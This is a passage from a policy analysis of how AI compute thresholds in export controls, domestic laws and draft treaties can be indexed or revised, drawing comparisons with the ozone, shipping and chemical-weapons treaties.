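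If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and k is 10, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run a year later is five times bigger, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶. With k at 10, the paper's median forecast is a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models above the threshold each year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for.

This index is fairly hard to game when it decides only who has to report. The leading developer sets the threshold by training the largest model, but that model is always covered. If it trained a larger one, it would mainly free its smaller competitors from reporting, which it has no reason to do. A smaller developer would like the threshold to rise but could raise it only by training the largest model in the world.

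Measuring F is harder. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and any error in an outside estimate of the largest run would move the threshold for everyone by the same factor. A regulator could require confidential reports, but anyone could then calculate the largest run's compute by multiplying the published threshold by ten.

A threshold tied to the largest training run so far can only rise. If other developers followed OpenAI in moving to smaller models with more post-training, the threshold would stay tied to an old, much larger run while better models fell below it. Using the largest run of the past year instead would allow the threshold to come down.

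The same formula fails in a treaty that bans runs above the threshold. If the ban starts at a tenth of the largest run and everyone obeys, nobody sets a new record and the limit never moves. Members could instead allow runs of up to twice the largest so far, but any developer that used the full allowance would double the next limit. With an update every three months, the limit could rise 16-fold in a year, about three times as fast as the largest runs have grown.

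A treaty meant to hold capability constant would need an index of algorithmic progress, and would divide the original limit by the measured gain in efficiency. This would give researchers great influence over the limit. If members had switched from the 2024 estimate of a threefold gain a year to Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain, they would have cut a three-year-old limit by a further factor of 37, even if the technology had progressed exactly as before.

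### Following a rival's best chip

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a different index for chip exports. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August 2025, Moolenaar called for a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China only chips that were marginally better than the best one China could make itself on a commercial scale. As a formula:

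T(t) = (1 + m) × R(t)

R(t) is the performance of the best Chinese chip and m is the permitted margin. The Bureau of Industry and Security would calculate limits for four measures: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed at which chips exchange data. Each year, American intelligence agencies would assess what chips China could make.

Moolenaar objected to limits that follow American technology, such as letting China buy the fourth-best American chip or one with half the performance of the best. Half of the B200's TPP is 18,000, which is already 50 per cent more than the Ascend 910C's, Huawei's chip. If the next American chip were twice as fast, the half-performance limit would let China buy chips with a TPP of 36,000, even if Huawei had made no progress. American progress would not change the limit under the rolling threshold.

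The letter does not define how large a "marginal" improvement is, so officials who chose the margin would in effect be choosing which Nvidia chip to sell. Suppose a chip has to stay within the margin on every measure, with only TPP and memory bandwidth compared here. A 10 per cent margin over the 910C would allow a TPP of up to 13,200 and a bandwidth of up to 3,520 GB/s. The H20 has a low TPP but would fail because its bandwidth is too high. It would pass with a margin of 25 per cent, and the H200 would pass with one of 50 per cent.

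They would also have to decide which Chinese chip counts. The chip must be produced at commercial scale, so China can't raise the threshold with a prototype, but the letter doesn't specify how much production that requires. Chinese buyers who wanted better American chips and American companies that wanted to sell them would both gain from a high estimate of Huawei's abilities. Intelligence agencies could resist pressure for a high estimate better than officials who relied on Huawei's advertised specifications, but companies would then see the limits without the evidence behind them. American supercomputer manufacturers had a similar complaint in the 1980s, when the terms of the arrangement with Japan were secret.

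Specifications may also be a poor guide to how useful a chip is. Moolenaar cited a newspaper report that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips because of persistent technical problems. If that report is right, an American chip that only matched the specifications of Huawei's could still be a large improvement for Chinese developers.

To stop China from buying huge numbers of permitted chips, Moolenaar proposed a second index, on total compute:

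permitted imports = 0.1 × A(t) − D(t)

A(t) is the total compute of the United States, and D(t) is the compute China has from chips it made itself. If the United States has 100 units and China has made 2, China may import 8. If China has made 6, it may import 4. If it has made more than 10, it may import nothing, but the United States has no way to make it stop producing.

Moolenaar's figures suggest that the cap would leave a lot of room for imports. The letter puts Huawei's production at up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and American deployment at around 14 million. If every chip counted equally and the cap applied to one year's chips, China could import 1.2 million, six times what Huawei could make. This estimate is rough because chips differ greatly in performance. Large imports would suit Moolenaar's other aim of keeping China dependent on American hardware.

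The two indexes give China a reason to make American analysts overestimate the quality of Huawei's best chip and underestimate Huawei's output. The first error would let China buy better American chips, and the second would let it buy more of them.

Genuine progress by Huawei would have mixed effects on China too. Each time Huawei caught up, it would face competition from a slightly better American chip. This competition is intended, but it would also give Beijing a reason to keep American chips out, as it did when it discouraged companies from buying the H20.

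The administration did not adopt this proposal. The H200 rule of January 2026 set fixed performance limits instead. Its limit on quantity is indexed to American sales of the same product, which exporters can count from their own records. This index is easier to administer than one that relies on intelligence about Huawei, but it does not measure whether the exports would help China catch up.

### Following the best open model

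The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The control began at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and commentators usually describe it as also exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one. If officials compared models by training compute, the threshold would be:

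T(t) = the larger of 10²⁶ and O(t)

O(t) is the compute used to train the best open-weight model. If someone published the weights of a new best model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, closed models trained with that much compute or less would no longer need a licence.

The reasoning is sound, because a licence requirement achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something just as good. The data would also be easier to check than Huawei's production, since anyone can test a published model. However, a foreign developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen an American control by publishing a model, which would be reasonable if the model was strong. But if the index counted only compute, a developer could publish a mediocre model trained with a wastefully large amount of compute and raise the threshold without giving anyone a new capability.

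The more likely error is that the threshold stays too low. A developer with better algorithms could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a freely downloadable model that matches a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The threshold would stay at 10²⁶, so the closed model would still need a licence. Comparing capabilities instead of compute would fix this, but officials would then have to choose the tests.

The rule fixed its chip allocations in advance instead of indexing them, to give companies predictability. The government dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how well the moving threshold worked.

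### Does a formula end the bargaining?

An indexed threshold changes even when talks fail, so a government that benefits from an outdated limit cannot keep it just by refusing to negotiate. India's dispute over rice subsidies might never have arisen if the farm agreement had adjusted its 1986–88 reference price for inflation. Herweg and Schmidt's model also supports indexing the term that goes out of date, provided the index follows the best value closely.

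Governments still have to agree on the formula, and accepting an index can itself be a concession. In the earlier example, two states prefer limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms lower both preferred values by half an order of magnitude a year. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ suits the laxer state better each year for two years, until its preferred value reaches the limit. A limit that fell as fast as the preferred values would stay one order of magnitude below what the laxer state wants, so that state would ask for something in return.

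It could ask for a higher starting point. The table shows, in orders of magnitude, how far each limit is from the limit each state prefers.

| Year | Laxer state: fixed at 10²⁵ | Laxer state: indexed from 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Stricter state: fixed at 10²⁵ | Stricter state: indexed from 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
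| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

For the first three years, each state does as well under the fixed limit as under the indexed one. By year four the indexed limit is better for both, unless they have renegotiated the fixed one. With the indexed limit, they bargain once, over the starting number, instead of every few years.

A self-adjusting threshold only works if governments agree on the rate of adjustment. A state that wants a laxer threshold will cite low estimates of algorithmic progress, and one that wants a stricter threshold will cite high estimates. Even a small difference in the rate matters more each year. Agreeing early may be easier, because governments know less then about who will gain from a particular formula. But if one member wants to hold capability constant and another wants to restrain only the leaders, they need formulas that move the threshold in opposite directions, and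 no formula can settle that disagreement.

Members could limit the damage from a bad index by capping how far it can move the threshold without their consent. For example, a treaty might let the threshold fall by a factor of between two and five each year. If researchers then published an estimate of sixtyfold progress, the threshold would fall only fivefold, and members would have time to examine the evidence. The cap would also reduce what anyone could gain by manipulating the data.

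An index in a domestic rule binds a government only as firmly as the rest of the rule, since the Bureau of Industry and Security can replace a formula as quickly as a number. Officials may also prefer to decide for themselves when to raise a limit, as the Defense Department did in 1999 when it refused to let the supercomputer limits rise automatically.

A formula also leaves the unit of measurement unchanged. An indexed MTOPS limit would have kept rising through the 1990s while buyers linked ordinary computers into clusters. Japan's procurement threshold could have a similar problem, because the clause that sets it refers to theoretical peak speed without specifying how many bits the numbers have. A tender in Japan's official gazette, *政府調達令和8年3月16日* (2026), asked for graphics processors capable of at least 18,000 trillion FLOP per second on four-bit numbers and 150 trillion on 64-bit ones.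 The four-bit figure is about six times the threshold of 2,880 trillion, and the 64-bit figure is about a twentieth of it.

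## Does it help to let a regulator or a majority change the number?

When a formula or its unit of measurement stops working, governments can let a regulator replace it or let a large majority of members decide for everyone. Either option avoids reopening the whole agreement, but each government loses some control over what it has agreed to.

### The ozone treaty's two routes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members can use an adjustment to change the size or timing of the cuts for chemicals already on its lists. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

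The *Montreal Protocol* sets out the procedure for adjustments:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before they meet.
2. Members try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

At first the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which protected the biggest users. The 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. If 150 developing countries and 45 others vote, a proposal needs 130 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 23 from the others. The developing countries therefore cannot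 impose a cut on the others by themselves.

Members used both routes at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments took effect a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect after more than two years, in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it. Adjustments adopted in December 1995 also took eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

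Members have always adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped, since a country that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle. But substitutes for the chemicals were getting cheaper, so the members might have agreed without the rule.

### Silence as consent at sea

The effect of changing the procedure is clearer in shipping treaties. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, each of which needed acceptance by two-thirds of the convention's members. None got enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

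The agency's founding treaty still works this way. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* records that amendments adopted in November 1993 took effect in November 2002. Another set, from December 2021, had not taken effect by mid-2026.

In 1974 governments wrote a new safety convention with a procedure called tacit acceptance. A technical amendment takes effect after two years unless more than a third of the members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The agency's safety committee can shorten the wait to as little as one year by a two-thirds vote, according to the treaty text on i-law. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months.

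The new procedure changed the reversion point. A government that did nothing used to help keep the existing standard, but under tacit acceptance it helps the new one take effect. Many of the governments that had not accepted probably had no objection and had just not done the paperwork, which is why the change made such a difference. It would do less for a compute limit that powerful members actively oppose.

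A government that objects to a safety amendment can opt out of it, and one that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year. A compute treaty could copy the one-year exemption to let developers finish training runs they had already started. A permanent opt-out would be more dangerous, because the country that opted out could train the models the new limit was meant to prevent.

### Nerve agents and the Wassenaar veto

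The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an easier procedure for technical changes. Any one member can defeat an ordinary amendment by voting against it, but a technical change to the treaty's lists of chemicals goes first to an executive council. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it passes. If a member objects, the conference of all members can still approve it by a two-thirds vote.

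Members first used this procedure to add chemicals after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents that October, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made its own proposal. The conference adopted versions of both by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

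The convention had always banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the ban never depended on how quickly members updated the list. Adding the agents to the list brought them under the rules on declaration and inspection. A compute treaty could work similarly if it banned dangerous AI development in general and used the threshold to decide who must report. Inspectors would still need a way to recognise a dangerous model below the threshold.

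The Wassenaar Arrangement has no such fallback vote. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, allied governments have struggled to get its agreement to new controls. Several have instead adopted matching national controls. In September 2024 the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chip-making equipment, but let companies ship them without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. The European Commission added similar items to the EU's control list in 2025.

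Parallel lists restrict only a government's own exports, so they would not help one that wanted a rival to accept a lower training limit.

| Procedure | Who can block a change | Whom it binds | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | All members | About 8 months |
| Montreal amendment | Each country, for itself, by not ratifying | Countries that ratify | About 25 months for the 1990 amendment |
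| Tacit acceptance in shipping | More than a third of members, or the owners of half the tonnage | All except those that object | 18–24 months |
| Chemical weapons lists | More than a third of those voting | All members | About 6 months in 2019–20 |
| Wassenaar list | Any one member | Members, through their own laws | Varies by country |

### Who can update AI laws?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a delegated act, a form of EU legislation that fills in or updates parts of an existing law. Here too, the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. To block the change, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.

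The Commission had not used this power to change the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Parliament and the Council revised other parts of the Act that year but did not change the threshold either. Bertuzzi reported that the rules for these models were due to become enforceable in August.

Article 51 gives no date for updating the threshold. LexisNexis explains that when a law doesn't specify timing, the Commission can decide when to adopt such measures. The Commission can also tolerate an outdated threshold more easily because it can designate a single model below it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This helps when the threshold is too high, but when it is too low, each developer has to argue for its own exemption.

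President Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Secretary to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10²⁶ threshold, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order the following January. Congress has not passed a replacement, so no federal agency now has a training threshold to update.

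Accounts differ on whether California's vetoed 2024 bill let a state agency revise the compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that it did. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, write that the final draft had no provision for updates except for inflation. The bill as passed supports the first account, since it required the agency to set the compute figure from 2027. The inflation adjustment applied to a separate test based on the cost of training.

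The law California did adopt, in 2025, is more cautious. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. New York's law, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. An agency's general power to make rules does not normally let it change a number in a statute, so New York's office would need specific authority to change the threshold.

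### What the draft treaties propose

Proposals for an international limit start with very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which state a level above which training would be illegal. Those levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most detailed procedure for changing its numbers. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring from 10²² FLOP, and cap further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³ FLOP.

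A technical body would propose changes to these thresholds, and an executive council would oversee that body. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other members of the treaty could suggest amendments to the treaty itself, but the council could ignore their suggestions and adopt its own amendments by consensus.

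The emergency power suits a sudden discovery better than gradual progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by only about 9 per cent in thirty days. A steady decline would justify a permanent cut, which either country could veto. The draft also leaves unclear whether the head of the technical body could reissue a change that had lapsed.

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the treaty "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". But the rule makes it just as hard to tighten an outdated limit. To keep the limits from going out of date as quickly, they would restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would also have the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change the limits.

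The limit may need revising before the treaty takes effect, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined would happen one to two years after drafting. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty was drafted. The larger figure is more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025.

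Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes the same ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. All members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and a future international agency would adjust both figures. This gives smaller countries a bigger role than they have in Scher and colleagues' proposal. But the articles on revision contain no voting rule and no provision for disagreements between the members and the agency.

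### Would states join if others could outvote them?

A voting rule can end a deadlock, but it can also leave a member with a limit it would never have accepted. Suppose five countries have a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Their preferred limits are 10²³, 3.2 × 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and each country judges a limit by how many orders of magnitude it is from the one it prefers. As algorithms improve, all five preferred limits fall by half an order of magnitude a year.

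| Voting rule | Votes needed | First year in which a lower limit could pass | How far it could fall in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | Year 0 | Almost to 10²³ |
| Two-thirds | 4 | Year 1 | Almost to 10²⁴ |
| Consensus | 5 | Year 3 | Almost to 10²⁴ |

Under a simple majority, the country that prefers 10²⁶ could end up with a limit almost a thousand times lower on the first day, so it might refuse to sign. A two-thirds rule adds a year of delay but protects that country from the most extreme result.

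A cap on the size of each change would further reassure a country that fears being outvoted. Suppose the treaty is worth 6 a year to the country at the present limit, but minus 4 if the others outvote it and make a deep cut. It will join only if it thinks the chance of that is below 60 per cent. If the treaty caps each cut so that the worst outcome is still worth 1, the country gains by joining whatever it expects the others to do. Several capped cuts in a row could still add up to a deep one, so the treaty would also need a minimum time between cuts.

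The right to leave offers similar protection. An outvoted country in this example would lose 4 before it got out if it had to give a year's notice, and about 1.3 if it had to give four months'. Scher and colleagues require a year, and a country that leaves must also give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But easy exit weakens a treaty once it is in force, as Helfer argues.

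Finke doubts that governments would let an expert council decide when to relax a compute limit, because governments might care more than the experts about unemployment, for example, or be more willing to accept a risk. Finke suggests that a new organisation propose the conditions for raising the limit within five years, and that the members then try to agree on them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Alternatively, Finke suggests, the consent of a named group of members could be enough.

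Votes also matter less if the countries that lose them can ignore the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules. An international body might be able to update the chips' software, but it could not force a country with its own chip factories to put the mechanism in a new class of chips. The paper concludes that governments would have to keep renegotiating the thresholds that determine which chips need the mechanism.

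### Tightening and loosening by different rules

Members could also make it easier to lower a limit than to raise it. A two-thirds vote might be enough for a cut, while an increase would need consensus. This suits a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models, because better algorithms in effect loosen a fixed limit without a vote. Congress's 1998 defence act similarly required a report and a waiting period before the president could raise a computer limit.

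The drawback is that members would be more hesitant to accept any cut, since one country could later stop them from reversing it. The same fear produces gridlock in Dziuda and Loeper's model. An emergency cut that expired after a year would be easier to accept, and a second vote could make it permanent. Scher and colleagues' thirty-day limit follows the same logic but gives governments very little time to study the evidence.

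The case for making the threshold harder to raise is weaker for a domestic rule that only requires reports and tests. If the threshold is too low, hundreds of harmless models may need paperwork, and the regulator has less time for the dangerous ones.

### Lobbying and powers nobody uses

Companies can also lobby a regulator, and may find it easier than lobbying a legislature because fewer people are watching. Arnold and Bernardo discuss related worries about update powers, including that changes will surprise companies, that agencies will extend a law far beyond its original aim, and that agencies lack the expertise to choose a good number. They recommend giving the regulator enough staff and data, listing the evidence it must consider, and inviting public comment.

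They also recommend a purpose clause, which states what any future threshold has to achieve. For example, a law could let the regulator cover only the most advanced models, or only those that materially increase a named risk. Such a clause would limit overreach, and in the AI Act it would settle whether the threshold should go up or down. A company or government that wanted a different number would at least have to argue that it served the stated purpose.

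Miotti's proposed agency has a conflict of interest that a purpose clause would not remove. It would research very powerful AI systems, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The people who wanted to build such a system would therefore be judging whether it was safe enough to build. Members could avoid this by having one body do the research and another decide whether to lift the ban.

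The European and American examples so far suggest that regulators are more likely to leave the power to change the number unused than to overreach. The Commission has not changed its number, and the Commerce Department had the power to update its number for over a year without completing a rule. Neither had a deadline for choosing a new number. California's department has to give advice every year, but it has no power to act on that advice.

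Legislators could give a regulator both the power to change the threshold and a fixed date each year to publish a new number or explain why the old one should stay. The regulator could still defend an outdated figure every year, but it would have to give reasons that companies, legislators and outside researchers could challenge.
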